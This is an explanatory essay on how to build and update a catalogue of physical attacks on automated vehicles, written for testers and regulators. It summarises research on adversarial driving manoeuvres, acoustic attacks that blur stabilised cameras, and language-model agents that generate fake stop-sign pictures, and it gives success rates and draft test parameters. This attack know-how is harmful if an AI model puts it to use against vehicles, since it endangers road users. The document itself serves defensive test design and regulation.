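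The Good–Turing estimate needs less data. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. For example, if a catalogue contains 60 recorded attacks and 12 kinds of attack appear only once, the estimated chance that the next attack will be of a new kind is 12/60 = 0.2.

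The estimate is based on removing each of the 60 records in turn and checking whether its kind still appears among the other 59. For 12 records it does not, so each of those would have added a new kind if it had come last. The estimated chance that the next record will be of a new kind is therefore 12/60, or 0.2. This doesn't give the number of missing kinds, because a chance of 0.2 is compatible with one fairly common kind that nobody has recorded or with hundreds of very rare ones.

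Both methods also depend on what counts as a kind. If the maintainers merge six of the 12 rare kinds with common ones, for instance by filing paint under stickers, the estimate falls to 0.1, although they have learned nothing about attackers. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) examined this problem for ordinary traffic in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*. They had a neural network sort recorded highway scenarios into catalogues with different numbers of categories, then applied the coupon-collector method to each. They describe a trade-off between how well the categories separate the scenarios and how much data is needed to call them complete. They also point out that sorting by labels that experts define in advance cannot detect a scenario that none of the labels describes. Similarly, a clerk with a fixed list of attack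 labels would file a new attack under the nearest old one, and the catalogue would seem more complete than it is.

### Why published attacks are a poor sample

Even with well-chosen categories, published attacks do not meet the conditions of either estimate. Researchers choose topics that are new, affordable and likely to interest reviewers. A team that repeats a known attack on the same sensor has little to publish, so repetitions are scarce and too many kinds of attack appear only once. This makes the Good–Turing estimate too high. Researchers also attack the equipment they own. Most early LiDAR experiments used the same model, so attacks that work only on other products had little chance of appearing. This makes the estimate too low, and nobody knows which error is larger.

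The records in a catalogue are not independent. One successful paper on a laser attack leads to several follow-ups with the same laser, and these provide little evidence of what a different attacker would try. People who attack cars on the road would presumably prefer cheap methods such as tape, which a research group might consider too simple to study.

More seriously, attackers can read the catalogue. An attacker who learns that vehicles now resist taped signs will try something else, whereas the probability of fog stays roughly constant when a manufacturer improves its cameras. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of attackers use listed attacks and 10% use unlisted ones. If the catalogue leads manufacturers to fix the listed weaknesses, and half of the first group then switch to unlisted attacks, the share of unlisted attacks rises from 10% to 55%. An estimate of that share made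 before publication would be far too low.

A maintainer can still use the Good–Turing calculation to describe the literature. If the result falls from 0.2 this year to 0.05 in five years, researchers are finding fewer new kinds of attack or have lost interest in looking for them. Neither number is an estimate of the chance that a car will encounter an unlisted attack.

### Random search for unknown scenarios

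Testers can look for missing scenarios themselves instead of waiting for somebody to publish them. ISO 34502 includes the search for unknown hazardous scenarios as a separate task and refers to Annex K, which covers "constrained random testing to identify unknown critical scenarios". The annex is informative, so a manufacturer can conform to the standard without using the method.

In constrained random testing, software draws the values of a scenario at random and rejects combinations that break a rule, such as two cars in the same place. *Test Scenario Generation for Driving Simulators Using Constrained Randomization Technique* (2017) applied this method to driver assistance and automated systems, with the aim of limiting the enormous number of possible inputs without having to choose each test by hand.

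For a blinding attack, the software might sample the lamp's brightness, angle and flicker rate together with the traffic around the vehicle. The tests could show that a moderate light at an unusual angle is worse than the brightest one straight ahead. This helps with combinations and, if the constraints are loose enough, with ranges. It does little to find new kinds of attack, because a program that only has fields for a lamp cannot generate an attack that uses sound.

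Random search also often misses rare failures. If one in 10,000 combinations is dangerous, 1,000 random runs have less than a 10% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 runs. Harmful sticker patterns may make up a far smaller share of all possible patterns, so a search that learns from earlier results is better for finding them.

Researchers can measure how good a search is by planting faults for it to find. In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based* (2021), researchers planted several faults in a simulated vehicle and compared random generation of situations with a method that steers towards situations not yet covered. Both triggered about the same number of faults, but the coverage-based method revealed more about the weaknesses of the driving software. A laboratory could do the same with attacks by giving a search team a vehicle with 20 weaknesses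 that only the organisers know. If the team finds eight, the search's detection rate for weaknesses of that sort is 40%. The organisers can plant only weaknesses they have thought of, so the rate for weaknesses nobody has thought of is probably lower.

### Tuning to a public list

A public catalogue lets manufacturers prepare for the exact attacks in it, which is partly its purpose. If a manufacturer responds to the entry on taped signs by comparing every sign with the stored map, the vehicle becomes safer against many altered signs. If it instead adds the catalogue's pictures to the classifier's training data, the vehicle may pass the test with the same result but still misread a sign with slightly different tape.

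A fixed list can also lose its value even if nobody intends to cheat. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that a recorded drive may be a good test for one system and irrelevant for another, and that each new system needs new test cases. In an example from Hauer and colleagues, one version of the software changes lanes too close to another car, and the test reveals the fault. The next version requires a larger gap than the test provides, so it never changes lanes. It passes, but the test no longer examines a lane change. Similarly, an attack test can stop testing the attack if a new version slows down earlier and no longer reaches the place where the attack was effective.

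The usual remedy is for the authority to reserve some tests, which it does not publish in advance, and compare a vehicle's results on the public and reserved tests. If a vehicle passes 98 of 100 public tests but only 70 of 100 reserved tests of similar difficulty, its manufacturer has probably tuned it to the public list.

Such tests are hard to keep secret because the vehicle's cameras record the attacks, so after one test day the manufacturer may have a picture of every reserved sticker. It is therefore better to publish the rules for generating the attacks and draw the actual values shortly before each test. The manufacturer then knows that tape of 5 to 15 cm may appear anywhere on the digit, but cannot train on the exact length and position used. The authority should record the values so that a manufacturer that fails can repeat the test and dispute the result.

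Tests that use values drawn from public rules reveal tuning within a known kind of attack. To find out how a vehicle copes with unknown kinds, the authority would have to withhold an entire kind. But if it knows of a cheap and dangerous attack, it ought to warn manufacturers, because cars already on the road may be vulnerable. It could reasonably withhold a harmless variant, or keep a new attack back for a few months while manufacturers of vulnerable vehicles fix the problem. In both cases, the reserved set would contain few truly unfamiliar attacks.

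### Attacks by driving manoeuvre

Some attackers may need no equipment other than a car. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues developed software that searches for ways another car can make an automated vehicle crash by driving near it. The attacker's car must obey seven constraints, including following signals, staying on the correct side of the road, keeping a safe distance and avoiding collisions, so that an observer would see nothing illegal. The program tries a manoeuvre in a simulator, measures how close the victim comes to breaking a safety requirement, and changes the manoeuvre to bring the victim closer to breaking it.

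In 14 driving scenes, the search found 219 successful attacks on OpenPilot and 122 on Autoware. In 73.3% of these attacks, the victim hit another vehicle, a person or a fixed object. Grouping similar paths left 28 distinct attacks.

In one attack on OpenPilot, the victim travels at about 36 km/h behind the attacker. The attacker brakes, and the victim slows too. The attacker then accelerates and turns right with the road. The attacker's car has blocked the camera's view of the bend for about a second, so the victim drives straight on and hits a wall. A human driver would probably have seen the bend earlier and remembered it.

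This attack fits the definition of a physical attack, because somebody deliberately changes the vehicle's surroundings to mislead it. But an impatient driver could make the same movements without bad intent. Song and colleagues begin with a real case in which a passing car made a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road, with no sign of malice. A tester cannot tell the attacker from the impatient driver, and the vehicle has to cope with both.

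There is therefore a strong case for leaving manoeuvres to ordinary traffic scenarios. Catalogues of those scenarios already include cut-ins and sudden braking, and testing them requires a second car, not special equipment. If an attack catalogue included every lawful path another car might take, it would have to cover all traffic, and nobody could claim it was complete.

Manoeuvre attacks could then belong to neither catalogue. JAMA sets its traffic ranges by probability and multiplies the probabilities of independent parameters. If one driver in 1,000 brakes that hard and one in 1,000 accelerates away at that point of the bend, the combination has a probability of one in a million and may fall below the threshold, but an attacker can do both on purpose every time. JAMA set aside many German and American accidents because somebody drove illegally, but that reason does not apply to these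 manoeuvres either, since they are legal.

It is also unclear how much bad driving by others an automated vehicle must tolerate. Zhang and colleagues would count a crash after tolerable misbehaviour as a weakness of the vehicle, and a crash after worse misbehaviour as a departure from its ODD. They know of no method for defining an ODD completely, so the boundary may be vague. A manufacturer could exploit this by declaring any manoeuvre that makes its vehicle crash to be outside the ODD.

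A workable rule would be to file manoeuvres with the traffic scenarios, mark those found by a search like Song and colleagues', and exempt the marked ones from the probability threshold. For manoeuvres, the attack catalogue would then need only a reference to the marked scenarios and entries for combinations with other attacks, such as a car that brakes while its passenger points a laser at the vehicle behind. The exemption should apply only to manoeuvres that a careful human driver could handle without crashing, because otherwise the search would fill the traffic catalogue with crashes that no vehicle could avoid. The published results do not establish how many of the 28 would remain. They come from a simulator, the attacker knew the victim's software, and OpenPilot relies on the driver to intervene.

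## How new attacks are added

A catalogue can only cover known attacks, so its maintainers need a procedure for adding new ones as people discover them. No such procedure seems to have been published for physical attacks on vehicles, so the steps below are a proposal.

1. Report: a researcher, manufacturer or authority describes the attack, the equipment, the sensor and the results.
2. Reproduction: a second laboratory repeats the attack, if possible on another product as well.
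3. Comparison: the maintainers check whether an existing entry already covers it.
4. Ranges: they set the parameter ranges and label each value "measured" or "judgement".
5. Trial runs: at least two laboratories run the draft entry, with no consequences for any vehicle, and compare their results.
6. Release: the maintainers publish a dated version, and an authority makes it binding from a later date.
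7. Retesting: the authority decides which approved vehicles have to take the new test.

Reproduction will probably take the longest, especially where the researchers published no code, as with the three sign attacks that Wang and colleagues rebuilt.

### Where reports would come from

*UN Regulation No. 155* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires manufacturers to monitor continually for attacks and vulnerabilities, including on vehicles already registered, and to check whether their security measures still work. They must deal with those that require a response "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation does not define. At least once a year, they must report the outcome to the approval authority, including any new attacks.

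ISO/SAE 21434 also requires manufacturers to collect information about new threats and assess which affect their products. The regulation's requirements correspond closely to that standard, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, guidance from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. A manufacturer can therefore largely use one monitoring process for both.

It is less clear whether this monitoring would pick up physical attacks. Annex 5 of the regulation lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. One row includes false satellite positioning messages, and another covers "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which could include a laser aimed at a LiDAR, unless "short range" applies to the sensors too. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, so an authority could ask about altered signs even without a row for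 them.

Manufacturers may also fail to recognise an attack, although the regulation requires them to be able to detect attacks from vehicle data and logs. A log might show that a car read 85 mph on a 35 mph road, but without a stored picture, an analyst could not tell tape on the sign from an ordinary reading error. The regulation also protects drivers' privacy, which may limit how many pictures a manufacturer can collect.

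In-service reports on automated driving have the same weakness. The new UN rules require manufacturers to monitor vehicles after release, which could resemble what the existing UN Regulation No. 171 requires for driver assistance. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers must report on the operation of driver assistance systems every year and demonstrate their safety management every three years until production ends. A yearly report might show that a vehicle model often brakes for no apparent reason, but somebody would still have to investigate whether an attacker was involved.

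The car industry also shares intelligence on cyber threats through an association called Auto-ISAC. Its *Automotive Threat Matrix* lists attackers' tactics and techniques, drawn from validated attacks and from peer-reviewed, reproducible research. This would also be a good standard for adding attacks to a catalogue. *Connecting the Dots* (Glikman, 2024) dates the matrix to March 2024 and describes it as modelled on MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used list of techniques for attacking computer systems. Auto-ISAC recommends the matrix for threat analysis and security testing, among other uses.

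Published research on sensor attacks could meet the matrix's standard, but it is uncertain how many such attacks the matrix contains. *Attack Mapping*, by the security company VicOne, takes some of its terms from Auto-ISAC and lists "ADAS Sensor Attack" (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems) among the vehicle techniques missing from MITRE ATT&CK. Even if the matrix has a similar item, a catalogue would need separate entries for lasers, sound and so on.

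Hariharan, Erséus and colleagues at Mälardalen University and Volvo Construction Equipment in Sweden propose a threat library that is closer to a growing catalogue. The library, described in *Towards a holistic approach to security validation of construction machinery*, combines the results of threat modelling and risk assessment. They update it continuously from revised threat models and public records of known weaknesses, such as the US National Vulnerability Database. Engineers pick the threats that could affect safety, write attack scenarios and run them on real control units connected to simulated ones.

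The team tried the method on one attack, which floods a machine's internal network with high-priority messages, one every 10 milliseconds. This delayed the messages that control the hydraulics. The example shows how an item in the library can become a test, but it involves no attack on a camera, LiDAR or radar. Vulnerability databases are a poor source of physical attacks because they mostly record flaws in particular products. An attack that uses a strip of tape would appear there only if somebody registered the resulting misreading as a flaw in one camera system.

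For now, academic papers are the most useful source of new sensor attacks because they include measurements. The maintainers would have to search for these papers, since research teams have no duty to report their results to a catalogue.

### Three possible changes to a catalogue

When the maintainers receive a report of an attack, they can check whether a tester could reproduce the attack by changing only the numbers in an existing entry. They then make one of three changes, depending on the answer.

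| What the tester would have to change | Change to the catalogue | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only values | Widen a range | A laser that works from farther away |
| One property that the entry does not mention | Add a parameter | A false LiDAR wall that moves |
| The equipment and most of the parameters | Add an entry | Electromagnetic interference with a LiDAR |

If the tester has to change nothing, the maintainers only add the report to the entry's sources.

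The maintainers should apply the rule themselves, because the people who submit attacks have an interest in the outcome. A researcher may prefer a new entry to a wider range, while a manufacturer may argue that an old entry, which its vehicle has passed, already covers the attack. The maintainers should also widen a range only for the conditions tested. If a paper reports a longer distance at a low vehicle speed, they should widen the distance range only for low speeds.

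### Acoustic attacks on camera stabilisation

An attack with sound illustrates the choice between the three changes. Many cameras have an image stabiliser, which measures the camera's movement with tiny motion sensors and compensates for it. Each sensor contains a small mass that moves when the camera moves. Sound at the mass's natural frequency makes it vibrate, so the sensor registers movement even though the camera is still. The stabiliser then compensates for this false movement, which blurs the image.

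Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*, calculated how the false readings change the image. If the sensor reports a rotation of ω radians per second and the exposure lasts T seconds, a point r pixels from the centre of rotation smears over a distance of

ω × T × r pixels.

With ω = 0.5 and r = 600, the smear is 10 pixels at an exposure of 1/30 of a second, but only 0.3 pixels at 1/1,000 of a second. The same sound could therefore do much more harm at dusk than in bright sunshine, when the camera needs only a short exposure. For a false sideways acceleration, the smear grows with the square of the exposure time and shrinks as the object gets farther away.

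The attacker does not need to know how the detection software works, because a search program tries different false movements and keeps those that bring the software closer to the desired error. But the attacker does need a camera of the same model to find the frequency at which its sensors respond.

The team first simulated the blur on 400 road images, 200 from each of two public collections, and tested five detectors, including Apollo's. Attempts to hide an object always succeeded. Attempts to make a detector report a nonexistent object of any type that matters in traffic succeeded 87.9% of the time, and attempts to make it mistake a real object for another such type succeeded 95.1% of the time. Making a detector report a nonexistent object of one particular type succeeded much less often, with average rates between 17% and 46%, depending on the detector and the images.

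For the road test, the researchers mounted a Samsung S20 smartphone in an Audi Q3 as the camera and placed a speaker about 10 cm away. They drove at an average of 20–30 km/h through four kinds of surroundings and later ran a detector on the recorded video.

| Attack | Average success | Lowest and highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding an object | 98.3% | 95.2% and 100% |
| Creating an object | 43.7% | 17.1% and 75.7% |
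| Changing an object into another | 43.1% | 15.0% and 81.4% |

The lowest and highest results each come from one five-second video of 150 images. Neighbouring images in a video are very similar, so 150 of them provide much less evidence than 150 separate drives. A catalogue would also need matching baseline runs without sound.

The results do not show that a stranger at the roadside could attack a passing car. In a separate measurement, 10 watts were enough to produce a false rotation of 0.5 radians per second from 1.1 m away. A car at 60 km/h would cross the 2.2 m within range of such a speaker in 0.13 seconds. An attacker would need much more power or a speaker attached to the car, which Ji and colleagues also consider. They did not test an automated vehicle's built-in camera, and they write that "it's not clear what products today are at risk".

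A catalogue organised by light and radio could easily have missed this attack, because the light from the road is normal and the sound affects a motion sensor rather than the image sensor. Sorting by effect would have helped more, but the vibration row in the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's camera matrix covers only errors of position or speed. The sound also made the system miss objects, detect ones that were not there and misidentify their type.

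Under the decision rule, the attack needs its own entry. The closest entry is for blinding a camera, but its parameters (light at the lens, wavelength and angle) do not apply, and the tester needs a speaker instead of a lamp. A first draft could look like this, though the ranges are again proposals.

| Parameter | Published value | Draft range |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The frequency at which the motion sensors respond | Found by a sweep for each camera model |
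| False rotation | 0.5 radians per second | 0.1–0.5 radians per second |
| Speaker's distance | 10 cm on the road; up to 1.2 m in a separate measurement | 0.1–1.2 m |
| Vehicle speed | 20–30 km/h on average | Up to 30 km/h; higher speeds labelled "judgement" |
| Light | Day, dawn and night images in the simulation | Day, dusk and night, with the exposure time recorded |
| Duration | 5 s | 0.5–5 s |

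### A second acoustic attack

The draft entry applies only to cameras with a stabiliser, but a later experiment suggests that this is too narrow. In *Giving AI a Headache*, Villavicencio-Garduño, Eren and colleagues (2026) used a webcam without a stabiliser and played tones between 0 and 200 Hz, far below the ultrasonic frequencies of earlier attacks. The webcam filmed 100 pictures on a monitor for three seconds each. At 20–30 Hz and 155–180 Hz, the share of confident detections fell by nearly 10%. The researchers suspect that the sound shook the light autofocus lens.

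The maintainers need to widen the entry's frequency range and add a parameter for how the vibration reaches the camera. The researchers had fixed the webcam rigidly to the speaker, so the vibration may have reached it through the mounting rather than through the air. Until somebody repeats the experiment with a gap between speaker and camera, the new frequencies should apply only to speakers attached to the vehicle. The maintainers should also remove the condition that the camera has a stabiliser.

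The maintainers should also add two separate frequency bands instead of extending the old range down to 20 Hz, because neither experiment supports including all the frequencies between the bands. The sweep needs small steps. Villavicencio-Garduño and colleagues searched for sensitive frequencies in steps of 10–50 Hz, and a 50 Hz step could skip the whole band from 20 to 30 Hz.

A simulator needs a description of the blur as well as the sound. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), a study of attacks on software that tracks objects across images, models the camera's movement during an exposure as a regular oscillation with adjustable parameters. Testers could use such a model for the effect version of the entry, after adjusting it to match blur measured on a real camera.

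### Attacks created by software

Software can also propose new attacks. In *MAGIC*, Xing, Chung and colleagues use three agents to create printed pictures that a detector mistakes for a stop sign but people do not. Each agent is a program built on a language model that can also interpret images. The first writes a description, and an image generator turns it into a picture. The second examines a photograph of a street and chooses the picture's position and size. The third checks whether the detector reports a stop sign with a confidence of at least 0.5 and whether the picture looks natural in its surroundings. If either check fails, the third agent suggests changes and the process starts again.

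In six digital street scenes, the pictures fooled three detectors in 79–91% of cases on average. The best versions of an earlier method, which used the same image generator without this feedback, reached 44–56%. The feedback made a large difference in one scene, where the first agent alone succeeded in 3% of cases and the complete system in 81%.

These rates measure how well the search works, not how dangerous its pictures would be to an unfamiliar vehicle, because the third agent consults the detector under attack and the system revises the picture until that detector accepts it. The evidence from real streets is thin. It covers only two locations, confidence was generally lower there, and no test used a vehicle. A language model judged whether the pictures looked natural, but the catalogue entry would need evidence of what human drivers notice.

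Before a generated attack picture enters a catalogue, testers would need to print it, film it throughout an approach and try it on detectors that were not used to create it. They would then test a moving vehicle with and without the picture, and ask people what they see. Their report should list the versions of the language model, image generator and detector, since the same instructions may produce different pictures after an update.

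Even a picture that meets these conditions should rarely get its own entry, because it is a fake sign and the catalogue already covers those. However, the experiments justify adding the background as a parameter in an entry for fake signs. In one street scene, a detector reported a picture from the earlier method as a stop sign with a confidence of 0.80, but it missed the same picture in another scene. Instead of storing thousands of similar pictures, the maintainers could add the generating program to the methods that testers use to search for effective ones.

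Automation can also change an old entry's feasibility rating. If a program replaces an expert, the attack becomes more feasible even though its physical parameters stay the same.

### Who decides and what they publish

A working group of authorities, test laboratories, manufacturers and independent researchers could decide on changes to the catalogue. Manufacturers know their sensors best and should be allowed to submit evidence, but they should not have a veto over tests their vehicles might fail. When the group rejects an attack, it should publish the reason so that the researcher can respond with a better experiment.

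The group could not make an entry binding by itself. Under Regulation 155, each approval authority sets its own assessment criteria and shares them with the others. If they cannot resolve a disagreement, the responsible UN working party must agree on a common interpretation, which all authorities then have to apply. An authority that added an acoustic test to its criteria might turn it into an international requirement this way. Adding a row to Annex 5 would be more direct, because an authority must refuse approval if a manufacturer has not considered every threat listed there. But that requires an amendment, and manufacturers would still only have to consider the threat, not pass a particular test.

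Publishing entries in full lets readers check them for errors, such as an impossible parameter range or, as in the Tallinn study, an average that includes missing results. But it also helps attackers and lets manufacturers tune their vehicles to the test. If only authorities and manufacturers can read the entries, though, nobody else can tell whether a test is so mild that every vehicle passes.

Secrecy achieves little for attacks from academic papers. Ji and colleagues, for example, published their code with their paper. Kevin Fu, one of the researchers, hoped that revealing the attack would help get ahead of hackers, according to Northeastern University's *There are ghosts in your machine*. His argument is reasonable as long as manufacturers have time to react before attackers do.

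The best compromise is to publish the method and withhold the details that make an attack work on a particular product. The public acoustic entry would say that the tester sweeps through a range of frequencies, how strong the sound is and what counts as a failure. Only the manufacturer and the authorities would receive the frequency at which a particular camera fails, until an update is available or a fixed deadline passes, so that the manufacturer cannot delay publication indefinitely. Drawing reserved test values before each test would limit how far manufacturers can tune their systems to the test.

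### How often to release a new version

Revisions to existing documents suggest how quickly a catalogue might change. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association has published four versions of its framework. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 155* dates the regulation's original text to 22 January 2021, and the regulation's third supplement entered into force on 10 January 2025.

| Document | From | To | Interval |
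|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese framework, versions 1 to 2 | 30 October 2020 | 28 December 2021 | 14 months |
| Japanese framework, versions 2 to 3 | 28 December 2021 | 15 January 2023 | 13 months |
| Japanese framework, versions 3 to 4 | 15 January 2023 | 1 March 2026 | 37 months |
| Regulation 155, original to third supplement | 22 January 2021 | 10 January 2025 | 48 months, or 16 per supplement |

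The Japanese association updates the framework "as necessary", with no fixed schedule. That works for ordinary traffic, because motorways and pedestrians change slowly. But a gap of 37 months between updates is too long for attacks, since during the last gap researchers went from attacking LiDARs at close range to hiding a pedestrian from a car travelling at 60 km/h.

A yearly release would suit a catalogue and coincide with manufacturers' yearly reports under Regulation 155. If an attack is cheap and easy for others to repeat, the maintainers could issue a supplement within weeks, label it provisional, and confirm or withdraw it in the next release. Each entry should keep its own version number, and each release should list the versions it contains. Old versions have to remain available because an authority may need to know years later which test a vehicle passed.

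### Vehicles already approved

A new entry is of limited use if it applies only to future models. Under Regulation 155, a manufacturer must notify the authority of any modification that affects a vehicle type's cyber security, and the authority can then require further tests. The discovery of a new attack does not start this procedure.

The yearly report, in which the manufacturer must confirm that its protection is still effective, is another way to reach approved vehicles. If the authority finds that the protection is not effective, it can demand a remedy. If the response is insufficient, the authority may withdraw the manufacturer's security management certificate, which is valid for at most three years, and the vehicle can then lose its approval. A catalogue would give the authority a standard test for checking the manufacturer's claim.

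The amount of retesting could depend on the change to the catalogue. If the maintainers widen a parameter's range, a laboratory would run only the new values. If they add a parameter, the laboratory would first repeat the most harmful earlier cases with that parameter added. A new entry would require the full test, but one vehicle could represent all models with the same sensors and software. If the manufacturer then sends a software update, the laboratory should also repeat the tests for some older entries, because a change that makes the camera ignore blurred images might make it miss real pedestrians in rain.

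Models no longer in production are the hardest case. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer's security management to cover a vehicle type until the last vehicle is off the road. But GlobalAutoRegs describes a request for the UN working party to clarify the legal basis of duties that continue after production ends, and which authority they concern. An attacker can choose a ten-year-old car as easily as a new one, but until the working party answers, it may be unclear who could order a new test for the older car.
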